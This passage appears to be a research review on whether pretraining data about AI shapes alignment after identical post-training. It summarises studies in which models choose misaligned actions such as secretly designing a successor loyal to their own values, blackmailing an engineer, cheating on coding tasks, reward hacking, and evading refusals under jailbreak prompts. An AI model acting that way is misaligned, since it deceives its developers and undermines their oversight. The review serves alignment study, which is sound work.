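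The evidence for this is only suggestive. Two models can use each format equally often but write different solutions and get different questions right. The same reversal occurred with GRPO, so it probably wasn't an accident of one PPO run, but it could still be peculiar to those two pretrained models.

Model size also affected the outcome. When the researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on all three datasets, it converged on prose, although prose was its rarest format at the start and TinyGSM's format was more accurate. It finished with higher accuracy than the small model trained on the same data. When pretraining included four passes of OpenMathInstruct1, the larger model converged on that dataset's format and the smaller one on TinyGSM's. Neither the starting proportions nor the starting accuracies reliably predicted which format would dominate, and using a small trial model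 to predict the larger model's format would have given the wrong answer.

### Gaps that remain after training

As noted earlier, a gap between differently pretrained models that survives substantial training would favor prior-anchoring. After PPO on the grade-school problems, Zhao and colleagues tested their larger models on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems:

| Solved problems in pretraining | Before PPO | After PPO |
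|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| All three datasets | 33.4% | 43.8% |

The gap between the first and last models grew from 28.6 to 34.2 points. This supports prior-anchoring less than it seems to, because the gap is in skill. A model that never learned to solve competition problems can't start solving them just because a reward favors correct answers. Both explanations of RLHF's success are mainly about behavior that a model can already produce, such as honesty or flattery, so training only has to change how often it occurs.

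The formats in *Echo Chamber* are closer to that kind of behavior, because the models could write in several of them from the start. But a preference for Python over prose is not a value, and a reward for correct final answers leaves a model little to exploit. These experiments show that pretraining data can determine the outcome of a fixed course of training, but not that good pretraining protects a model from a bad reward.

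Larger experiments have found similar gaps in skill. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. Worked reasoning problems made up a fifth of the data for one model and none of the data for another. After the same SFT and GRPO, with β = 0.001, the first model averaged 56.7 percent on a set of math, science and coding tests, and the second averaged 37.9 percent. Even with twice as much SFT, the model pretrained without reasoning data still scored below the weakest model pretrained with some.

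The researchers say the advantage widened at each stage of training, but they used different benchmarks at different stages, so the gaps aren't directly comparable. The better model had also seen the SFT examples during pretraining.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, compared adding data with enlarging the model. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a second model of the same size on that data plus 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, and a 4-billion-parameter model on the original data. They then trained checkpoints of all three with GRPO until performance leveled off. With the extra math data, reinforcement learning improved performance on competition problems substantially more. The larger model started out better but didn't improve more. The runs had converged, so the original model is unlikely to have lagged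 merely because training stopped too soon.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a more regular relationship in chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then gave them the same kind of SFT and reinforcement learning on puzzles. At a given amount of reinforcement learning compute, a model's pretraining loss predicted its final performance well. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. The same pattern appeared in a language model pretrained on mathematical text.

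On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning led the chess models to make correct moves that they had almost never made after SFT, though it also reinforced some wrong moves. It therefore did more than strengthen the models' existing preferences. That is a problem for any version of prior-anchoring that assumes rare behavior will stay rare.

### Equal settings, unequal optimization

Equal settings don't guarantee equal optimization, as the comparison of reference models A and B showed. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that as the variance of a model's rewards shrinks, the time needed to raise its average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The variance can differ between policies even when the reward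 model is the same.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the variance of the reward on a question is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. It is about 0.02 when a model succeeds 2 percent of the time and 0.25 when it succeeds half the time. A better-pretrained model may therefore learn faster just because its rewards are more informative. If so, a gap after equal training could be due to the weaker model being optimized less effectively rather than to an anchor.

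Checkpoints with the same starting accuracy can still improve by different amounts. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two checkpoints of an OLMo model that each solved 3.5 percent of a set of arithmetic problems and gave them the same reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. The best runs reached 8.5 percent from one checkpoint and 55 percent from the other.

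Another experiment also removed differences in the training responses. It compared a checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining with one from early in midtraining, which used more carefully selected data. Both learned from the same stored responses, with the same rewards assigned by coin flip. When the responses came from the earlier checkpoint, accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points for the earlier checkpoint and 4.5 for the later one. When they came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7.

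Coin-flip rewards give every response the same expected score, so according to the formula the best policy is the reference model. The gains must have come from how the models responded to noisy updates, and the two responded very differently to identical updates. This supports the idea that a prior includes how a model learns as well as which outputs it is likely to produce. But the checkpoints began with different accuracies, 2.5 and 13.5 percent, so this was not a comparison of models with identical outputs but different hidden tendencies. The effect also varied widely across midtraining checkpoints. In related runs where each model trained on its own responses, random rewards changed average accuracy by between −11.8 and +26.8 points.

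Chance can also create misleading differences. Bansal and colleagues trained one very early checkpoint twice, changing only the random seed. The training rewards were nearly identical, but one run greatly improved accuracy on test questions and the other barely did. This sensitivity had disappeared by 10 billion tokens of pretraining. Researchers comparing pretraining mixtures therefore need several runs from each model, especially if the models are weak.

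### What training can pick up

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) interprets the *Echo Chamber* results as evidence that reinforcement learning concentrates on patterns already present after pretraining. The questions used in training can also determine which of those patterns the model ends up using. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that already knew more than one way of reasoning trained on different proportions of two problem types. Accuracy was nearly perfect in every case, and the share of answers using one style closely matched the share of problems that suited it. A style that training seems to have amplified may therefore just suit most of the training questions.

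Pretraining still has to supply the behaviors that reinforcement learning selects among. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems with the same underlying arithmetic but different settings, such as a zoo or a school. They varied how often one setting appeared in pretraining, using only its simplest problems, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to both settings. The models failed to transfer their skills to that setting when it was absent from the pretraining data or made up 0.1 percent of it. At 1 percent they succeeded, even on problems with ten times as many steps as the examples they had seen in that setting.

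If bad behavior works the same way, making it ten times rarer in pretraining could prevent later training from finding it, but leaving even 1 percent might offer little protection against a reward that favors it. This is speculative, because the threshold probably depends on the task and on how many responses are sampled during training.

Zhang and colleagues studied one flaw in the reward, which gave full marks to correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. When they also rewarded correct intermediate steps, such errors became less common. Accuracy on harder problems, counting only correct answers with valid reasoning, rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. They changed the reward while keeping pretraining fixed, so the experiment can't show whether a better-pretrained model would have taken fewer shortcuts under the original reward.

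## The same post-training on models that read different things about AI

We learn little about whether pretraining can make a model honest by studying a preference for Python over prose. To find out, we need base models that differ in how readily they deceive people, seek power or resist being shut down. Such differences might come from what the models have read about AI. The web is full of science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive ones, and a model that has been told it is an AI may predict that it will behave the same way.

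Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) had already tried building preferences into pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They used a classifier to rate every sentence of the training text for toxicity, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. Their 124-million-parameter model still learned from the toxic sentences, but when it wrote after a "good" marker, its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining. Adding the markers only in the second half of training worked much less well. However, the same classifier rated both the training text and the finished model's output, so the experiment couldn't have detected overoptimization.

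### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models that differed only in what their training text said about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 550 billion tokens, including a midtraining stage of 50 billion. The first was trained on unfiltered text. For the second, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, which cut about 9 percent of the web text, including some harmless news articles. The third and fourth were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

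The test had 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from AI safety articles and a textbook. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and the other misaligned but useful to an AI with almost any goal. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions from articles, with nearly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The 1,503 textbook questions had no matching documents.

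The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. After post-training, the prompt described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

| What the model read about AI | Before, matching questions | Before, held-out questions | After, matching questions | After, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
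| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Before post-training, the aligned documents had a large effect, even on questions they didn't cover. The misaligned documents had a small effect on the questions they covered and none on the others.

Some of the unfiltered model's 45 percent may reflect confusion about the format. The researchers presented each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50 percent, and the unfiltered model favored one position most strongly. The questions are also easy for a strong model. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time when the prompt called it a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99 percent of the time when the researchers asked it to answer as a misaligned AI would. The questions therefore measure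 which answer a model associates with an AI assistant, which may differ from what it would do as an agent.

### What post-training changed

All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on roughly 260,000 response pairs. The aligned-documents model ended about 25 percentage points below the unfiltered one, compared with 36 points before post-training. This looks like what prior-anchoring predicts, which is that a difference between base models survives identical training.

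However, the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt makes post-training look more effective than it was. When the prompt said only that the model was an AI assistant, post-training hardly changed how three of the four models answered these questions. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time before post-training and 41 percent after, the filtered model stayed at 31 percent, and the aligned-documents model rose from 9 to 12 percent.

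Tice and colleagues point out that the gap may have survived post-training because the safety examples came from public datasets about toxic language and people misusing AI, whereas the test questions were about AIs deceiving people or seeking power. Training on the tested behavior was therefore light, even though SFT covered about 4 billion tokens, and a gap that remains after light training is weak evidence for anchoring. On a separate personality test, which measured traits such as narcissism, post-training removed most of the differences between the models.

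After post-training, the researchers also trained the models on 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions, and the rates of misaligned answers stayed about the same. The elasticity that Ji, Wang and colleagues described would have pulled the models back toward their pretrained behavior, but there was no sign of it.

### The model that read about misaligned AIs

The misaligned-documents model did better than the unfiltered model, scoring 13 points lower on the matching questions and 17 points lower on the held-out ones, although it should have finished worst. It was the only one of the four that post-training changed a great deal.

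Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can target bad behavior more easily when the model has seen a lot of it early in training. They cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which added posts from the forum 4chan to the pretraining data of 1-billion-parameter models. When 4chan made up 10 percent of the data, the base model's toxicity score on one set of prompts was 50, compared with 41 for a model trained without it. After DPO, the model trained on 4chan was the less toxic of the two, scoring 27 compared with 39. After SFT alone, the scores were 38 and 39, respectively.

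Li and colleagues think a model with more exposure to toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so training can suppress it without disturbing much else. They found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from that model's internal activity. This is a problem for the simplest form of prior-anchoring, in which a base model that behaves worse always produces a worse assistant, because a base model's knowledge of bad behavior can matter separately from how often it behaves badly.

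It is less clear that this explains the result in *Alignment Pretraining*. The post-training there wasn't aimed at deception or power-seeking, so it is odd that it suppressed them so well. The model's rate of misaligned answers had also dropped sharply early in midtraining, before any safety training and while its training data still included documents about misaligned AIs. The researchers could not explain the drop.

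They also trained versions that read the synthetic documents only late in training, either during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens at the end. These are the results on the matching questions, with the same prompts as before:

| When the model read the documents | Misaligned AIs, before | Misaligned AIs, after | Aligned AIs, before | Aligned AIs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 51% | 21% | 9% | 9% |
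| Midtraining only | 67% | 42% | 6% | 14% |
| Final billion tokens only | 74% | 43% | 1% | 9% |

The models that read about misaligned AIs late ended above the unfiltered model's 34 percent, as one would originally have expected. Perhaps bad examples help only when a model sees them early, or only when it sees many of them (the late models read about a tenth as many documents). Or the first model that read about misaligned AIs may have come from an unusual training run.

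### How much two identical recipes can differ

Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition because each took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Their error bars, usually two points or less, measure how much the answers varied with the wording of the prompt, but not how much the results would change if they retrained with another random seed.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) gives some idea of how much that might be. The researchers started with 1-billion-parameter base models from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining seeds per dataset. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, and tested the resulting 150 models on about 3,200 prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

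Pretraining data accounted for 49 percent of the variation in how often models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32 percent, and the post-training seed for 19 percent, although these shares are quite uncertain. A single model's rate typically differed from its dataset's average by 3.44 points. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23 percent of the time, judged by the average of all six models per dataset.

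If a single model's score has a standard error of 3.44 points, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 4.9 points. The aligned-documents model's 25-point advantage is about five standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. The filtered model's 6-point advantage after post-training is a little over one standard error and could easily be chance. The misaligned-documents model's 13-point advantage is between two and three standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. These estimates are rough, since 6.9-billion-parameter models answering two-choice questions may vary more or less than small models refusing harmful requests.

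The versions trained on the documents late avoid part of this problem. They started from the same pretraining checkpoint as the unfiltered model, so a lucky or unlucky pretraining run can't explain their differences, and they ranked in the expected order. They are probably the best evidence in *Alignment Pretraining* that how AI is described in a model's training data affects its answers after post-training.

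Chang and colleagues also found that random differences between pretraining runs persist through safety training. They compared which prompts succeeded against each model, as well as how many. The correlation was 0.98 between two post-trained copies of one base model, 0.81 between models from different pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.78 between models pretrained on different data. Even repeating a run with the same seed on different hardware produced models only slightly more alike than those from different seeds.

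The pattern of failures was so distinctive that the researchers could match all 75 base models to their second post-trained copies. This is some of the clearest evidence that post-training leaves much of a base model intact. It also means a "good prior" is partly a property of one training run, so a developer who repeats a successful pretraining recipe may get a model with different weaknesses.

### Equal settings and each model's own reference

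Apart from the single seed, the main weakness of *Alignment Pretraining* as a test of prior-anchoring is that changing the pretraining data changed both the initial model and the DPO reference, because each model was its own reference. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the aligned-documents model stayed aligned because of its weights or because DPO measured its margins against an aligned reference.

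The models had the same post-training data and the same β, but the researchers didn't match them on KL or reward gained. Some of the difference between the finished models may therefore reflect how much each one changed in training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, for example, DPO with identical settings lowered toxicity by less than 3 points for the model without 4chan data and by 22 points for the model with 10 percent.

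The DPO stage was probably also gentle. Tice and colleagues set β to 5. Under the loss given earlier, a pair's weight falls to 12 percent once the policy's margin exceeds the reference's by just 0.4 nats. (Some versions of DPO average over the tokens in a response, which would allow a much larger change at the same β.)

No stage used reinforcement learning, so the models never had a chance to find and exploit an error in a reward. The weak-optimization explanation predicts trouble when training pushes models to exploit such errors, so the aligned-documents model's good scores don't count against it.

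### Adding reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a follow-up with much heavier post-training. The researchers took three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents from *Alignment Pretraining* and another on the same amount of the misaligned documents, and gave the third no extra documents. All three then had the same SFT and reinforcement learning on math, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

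On the original two-choice questions, the three models finished in the expected order, though closer together than in the first study. On other tests, the differences mostly disappeared. In seven chat evaluations, the models trained on aligned or misaligned documents behaved at least as well as the model trained without them. Those two models clearly differed from each other on only two of the seven. The one trained on aligned documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on misaligned documents did better on questions about human well-being. All three models had similar average scores when tested as agents, including on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating.

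OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment failures more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behavior during reinforcement learning. If so, it matters that the documents discuss misbehavior, but it matters little whether the AIs in them behave well. Behavior improved during reinforcement learning on every chat evaluation except blackmail, even though it rewarded only correct answers. Reinforcement learning may have erased the effect of the documents in the other tests, or the documents may never have had much effect in situations so different from the ones they described.

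The type of post-training seems to matter too. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave a model documents about a fair but costly way of assigning shipping work, then trained it on cases where the fair choice was also the cheapest. In tests where the fair and cheapest choices conflicted, the documents raised the share of fair choices by 34 points after SFT, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

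Anthropic has had more success with documents about its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. By contrast, in Tice and colleagues' experiments, stories about good AIs had much less effect than documents closely matched to the test questions.

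Kutasov and colleagues believe that when safety training hasn't covered a situation, a model reverts to its pretrained expectations of how an AI behaves. Their evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. This is a more limited form of prior-anchoring, in which the prior matters most where later training gives little guidance. It would also explain why the gap in *Alignment Pretraining* remained after post-training on unrelated harms.

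They then gave several versions of a smaller model the same reinforcement learning, and the versions trained on the constitutional documents stayed ahead throughout. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

In related experiments, Anthropic varied the amount of alignment fine-tuning from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. At every amount, models first trained on documents about their intended behavior took fewer misaligned actions than models that were only fine-tuned, so more fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make the documents redundant. Here too, the documents and the fine-tuning had the same aim.

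### When the training itself is bad

RLHF's success is puzzling because the reward is flawed, so the most relevant experiments are those in which post-training teaches something harmful. In one, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on subtly dangerous medical, financial or sports advice. Such narrow training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. All four models developed it, including the aligned-documents model, which had by far the best record beforehand. No pretraining mixture gave consistently more resistance than the others.

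Documents that prepare a model for the bad training may work better. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token to mark a "quarantine" mode. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AIs may behave badly in this mode for research purposes but behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a prompt saying it was in quarantine mode.

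Outside that mode, the model averaged 17 percent misaligned behavior on a range of tests unrelated to the advice, compared with 41 percent for a model with the same fine-tuning and prompts but without the documents. The same harmful training therefore had different effects depending on what the model had read beforehand, which is the kind of protection that prior-anchoring needs. But the protection wasn't very reliable. It didn't hold up consistently in models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling those used in the fine-tuning brought back some of the bad behavior even without the token. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a simpler method, with no special midtraining, worked at least as well. They told the model during fine-tuning that it was an assistant that deliberately gives harmful advice, then removed that instruction before testing.

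## Models that look alike until further training

The models that Tice and colleagues compared already behaved differently before post-training, and the same post-training changed some of them much more than others. A cleaner test would compare models that behave alike, differ only in their pretraining, and then gain the same amount of reward. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) comes closest to this test. In its main reinforcement learning experiment, two models that refused harmful requests about equally often learned the same arithmetic task equally well, but one model's refusal rate fell nearly three times as much as the other's.

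### Six branches of one checkpoint

The researchers started from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that was about 49 billion tokens into its pretraining. They made six copies, or branches, and pretrained each on 500 million more tokens from a single source. Two sources were ordinary web text with different filters, the third was mathematical web pages, and the fourth was synthetic educational text. The fifth was normative text about how AI systems should behave, including OpenAI's published specification for its models. The sixth was safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

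All six branches then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, including refusals of harmful requests, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. DPO used β = 0.1 and each branch's own SFT model as the reference.

After SFT, the web-text branch refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests and the safety-text branch refused 88.2 percent. They were also within about a point of each other on instruction following and general ability. This match means less because both models were weak. Each scored about 25 percent on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test, which is about what guessing would give.

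### Measuring what training removes

Lu and colleagues define refusal erosion as

erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after the next stage

Final refusal rates alone don't show how much refusal each model lost, because they also depend on how much it started with. If further training lowers one model's refusal rate from 95 to 75 percent and another's from 80 to 70, the first still refuses more often, although its rate fell twice as far.

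The table gives erosion under DPO, in percentage points, on three sets of harmful requests. It includes a model that went from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to SFT with no extra pretraining.

| Test | No extra pretraining | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

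The safety branch started slightly lower but finished higher, at about 64 percent compared with 57. Two-thirds of the 8.2-point difference in average erosion comes from XSTest, which has only 200 unsafe prompts, but the safety branch lost less on every test.

The researchers counted a response as a refusal if a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared near its start. A trained classifier matched these labels on at least 97 percent of responses and produced nearly the same gap between the branches. The researchers also removed test prompts that overlapped with the safety text, including about a fifth of those from BeaverTails.

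### Equal reward from different starting points

DPO has no single score that shows how much each branch learned, so the reinforcement learning experiment is a better comparison. The researchers used GRPO to train the web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers between 1 and 1,000, with a program checking the answers. Both branches began near zero, improved at about the same rate, and reached 59.4 and 58.7 percent accuracy on new problems. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch.

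The result was similar with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Both branches reached about 40 percent accuracy, and refusal fell by 18.2 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch.

These experiments match settings, training steps and reward gained, which are three of the four meanings of equal optimization discussed earlier. They may not match the fourth, KL. The GRPO objective included a KL penalty toward the SFT model, but Lu and colleagues report neither its coefficient nor how far the policies moved.

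Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal KL, even when both models start near zero. Raising the chance of success on a problem from p to q requires a KL divergence of at least

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A model that starts at 1 percent accuracy needs a KL of at least 2.0 nats to reach 59 percent, and one that starts at 0.1 percent needs at least 3.4. On the 400 test problems, those starting points would differ by only three or four correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL on the new task predicts how much a model forgets, so if the safety branch happened to need less KL to learn the arithmetic, that could explain some of its advantage.

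After DPO, the KL from the SFT model on held-out UltraFeedback responses was about 0.0162 per token for the web branch and 0.0146 for the safety branch. This is a rough estimate based on the most likely tokens. If erosion were proportional to KL, the 10 percent difference between the branches would account for about 3 of the 8 points. In the one seed checked, DPO changed the two branches' weights by almost exactly the same amount, so a failure to change the safety branch doesn't explain why it kept its refusals.

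After DPO, both branches ranked the preferred response higher in only about half of the held-out pairs, so neither seems to have learned much about the preferences. Yet the web branch had lost more than a third of its refusals. Evidently, a stage of training can change other behavior substantially even when it barely improves performance on its own objective.

### Why arithmetic should affect refusal at all

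According to the formula for the best policy, training on arithmetic shouldn't change refusal in either branch. For any one prompt, the formula gives a new refusal rate of

E_ref[s · exp(r/β)] / E_ref[exp(r/β)]

where s is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and both averages are over the reference model's responses. The arithmetic reward doesn't distinguish between responses to a harmful request, so r is effectively constant there and the exponentials cancel. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, prove a more general version, in which safety stays the same whenever reward and safety are statistically independent.

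The lost refusals must therefore have come from the shared parameters, because learning about divisors changed parameters that the models also used to answer harmful requests. A KL penalty measured on arithmetic prompts limits this only indirectly. Pretraining on safety text seems to have changed how far the effects of later training spread, while leaving the model's measured behavior before it almost the same. This is stronger evidence than the experiments on Python and prose formats that a prior includes more than a list of response probabilities.

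A 17-point drop in refusals after arithmetic training is unusual, however. Cho and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on math or code largely preserved the safety of Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama and Qwen assistants with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Average performance on other tasks, including two safety tests, didn't noticeably drop, and removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Lu and colleagues' models had much less pretraining and could barely do the arithmetic at first, so they may have had to change more to learn it. If so, safety text could give the most protection to models that are unusually easy to disturb.

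### What the text contained and when it came

Most of the other sources gave little or no protection. The differently filtered web text and the math pages didn't help. Normative text helped a little on AdvBench and XSTest but made erosion worse on BeaverTails. The normative text contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text did, so the safety branch's protection probably didn't come only from memorized refusals. Lu and colleagues suggest that it came from combining harmful scenarios with critiques.

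The synthetic educational text complicates this explanation because it wasn't about safety, yet it gave substantial protection on XSTest and some on BeaverTails. After DPO, that branch's overall refusal rate was statistically indistinguishable from the safety branch's. The researchers don't know why. They also probed the models' internal activity for a direction associated with refusal, but the probe didn't clearly separate the web and safety branches.

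The order of training mattered a great deal. The researchers trained two more branches on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of filtered web text, changing only the order. Average erosion under DPO was about 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first, so a relatively short stretch of ordinary web text was enough to remove the benefit.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) seems to report the opposite result. Sam, Goyal and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data at the start, after 20 percent of training, or after 60 percent. After safety training and then fine-tuning on math, the model that began receiving safety data at 20 percent was the safest under ordinary sampling. But the safety data, once introduced, continued to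 the end of pretraining, so the two results are compatible if an early start helps and a long final stretch without safety data hurts.

Lu and colleagues used three random seeds for SFT and DPO but only one for the extra pretraining. Chang and colleagues showed that a single pretraining run can be unrepresentative. Lu and colleagues started all their branches from the same checkpoint, which removes much of that risk. A separate branch, trained on the safety text for a single pass of 219 million tokens, also had nearly the same protection.

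The result also held when the researchers repeated the web and safety comparison on a different model, Pythia-1B, after about 50 billion tokens of pretraining. DPO lowered refusal by 25.3 points in the web branch and 10.5 points in the safety branch. The safety branch had slightly less refusal to lose, since it started at 79.6 percent and the web branch at 84.3. But it still finished 10 points higher, so the difference in starting points can't explain the whole result.

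### Hidden differences in other experiments

Similar differences can appear without any safety text. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models with different amounts of text about music. They then trained each model on music text until it stopped improving, and all the models predicted such text about equally well. After further training on chemistry text, the models pretrained on more music text forgot less of it.

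More exposure to music text could explain that result, so Feng and colleagues also held the total amount fixed. Moving some of it from post-training into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after post-training but better after the chemistry training. A developer who compared the models on music before the chemistry training would therefore have chosen the one that ended up worse.

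Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models after the same safety post-training. One had ordinary pretraining, and the other had safety data throughout. They measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. Fine-tuning on grade-school math raised it from 2.6 to 14.2 percent in the ordinary model, but only from 0.2 to 0.8 percent in the safety-pretrained one. The safety-pretrained model was also much less capable, scoring close to chance on two multiple-choice tests, so it may have seemed safer partly because it was unable to give harmful answers.

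Their next experiment largely avoids that problem. They trained two copies of the ordinary model to imitate the safety-pretrained one. One copy wrote its own responses and learned to reduce the KL divergence of its next-token probabilities from the safety-pretrained model's. The other learned from responses that the safety-pretrained model had written. The copies were similarly capable, and attacks on each succeeded less than 0.4 percent of the time. After the same math fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 5.2 percent of the time on the first copy and 15.5 percent on the second.

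The more durable copy had ordinary pretraining but learned, on its own responses, to stay close to a safer model, much as a KL penalty pulls a policy toward its reference. So a developer can't attribute a behavior to good pretraining just because it survives further training.

### The same dose in a longer pretraining run

Modern models pretrain on trillions of tokens, so Lu and colleagues also added the 500 million tokens to later OLMo checkpoints:

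| Earlier pretraining | Final text as a share of earlier pretraining | Reduction in erosion from safety text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The reduction is for the safety branch relative to the web branch. The 9.1-point figure is higher than the earlier 8.2 because it includes the overlapping test prompts. The middle result had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across three seeds, so the true effect could easily be zero.

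The researchers conclude that the protection depends on the amount of final text relative to earlier pretraining. When they shortened the extra pretraining at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, 50 million tokens still had a clear effect, but 5 million had almost none. This evidence is only suggestive, because shortening the extra pretraining also reduces the absolute amount of safety text.

The 4-trillion-token model also had less loss of refusal to prevent. After DPO, its web branch still refused about 85 percent of harmful requests, so it can't have lost more than 15 points, compared with 32 for the early checkpoint. Longer pretraining may have made refusal more robust regardless of the final training text. A better test would train the 4-trillion-token model on about 40 billion tokens of safety text, or 1 percent of its earlier pretraining. That would require repeating the documents in the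 existing safety corpus more than 180 times.

Because the effect fades, the 49-billion-token result may not apply directly to commercial models. The 340 million tokens of documents in OpenAI's experiment may likewise have been too few to matter much in realistic tests.

### More refusals, but perhaps no less harm

The safety text didn't clearly make the OLMo model better at deciding what to refuse. On safe or borderline requests that sound dangerous, DPO reduced the safety branch's refusal rate by 13.5 points less than the web branch's. This gap was much larger than the safety branch's advantage on AdvBench or BeaverTails. The safety branch had kept a general tendency to refuse, including many refusals that DPO might usefully have removed. Pythia did better, with its two branches refusing almost the same share of these requests after DPO.

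Lu and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether responses were harmful, and found at most a weak difference between the OLMo branches. Perhaps a model this small often fails to write anything dangerous even when it tries to comply. Tests of sycophancy and other values showed no consistent effect, because the results changed with the scoring method. The safety branch also scored about a point lower on general ability. So the evidence is about how durable refusal is, and doesn't show that the safety branch had better values.

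This gives prior-anchoring limited support. Pretraining affected how much good behavior survived the same later training, even though SFT had taught that behavior and the models showed it equally often beforehand. But neither DPO nor GRPO rewarded refusal, and the arithmetic reward was accurate. The models lost refusals as a side effect of learning something else, not because training found and exploited an error in the reward, which is the case the weak-optimization explanation is about.

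Protection against side effects may not carry over to that case. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on documents meant to stop reward hacking from leading to wider misalignment, then gave it reinforcement learning with a reward it could cheat. It learned to cheat almost every time, as did a model that hadn't been trained on the documents, and it ended up more misaligned.

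## How little contrary training overrides a curated prior

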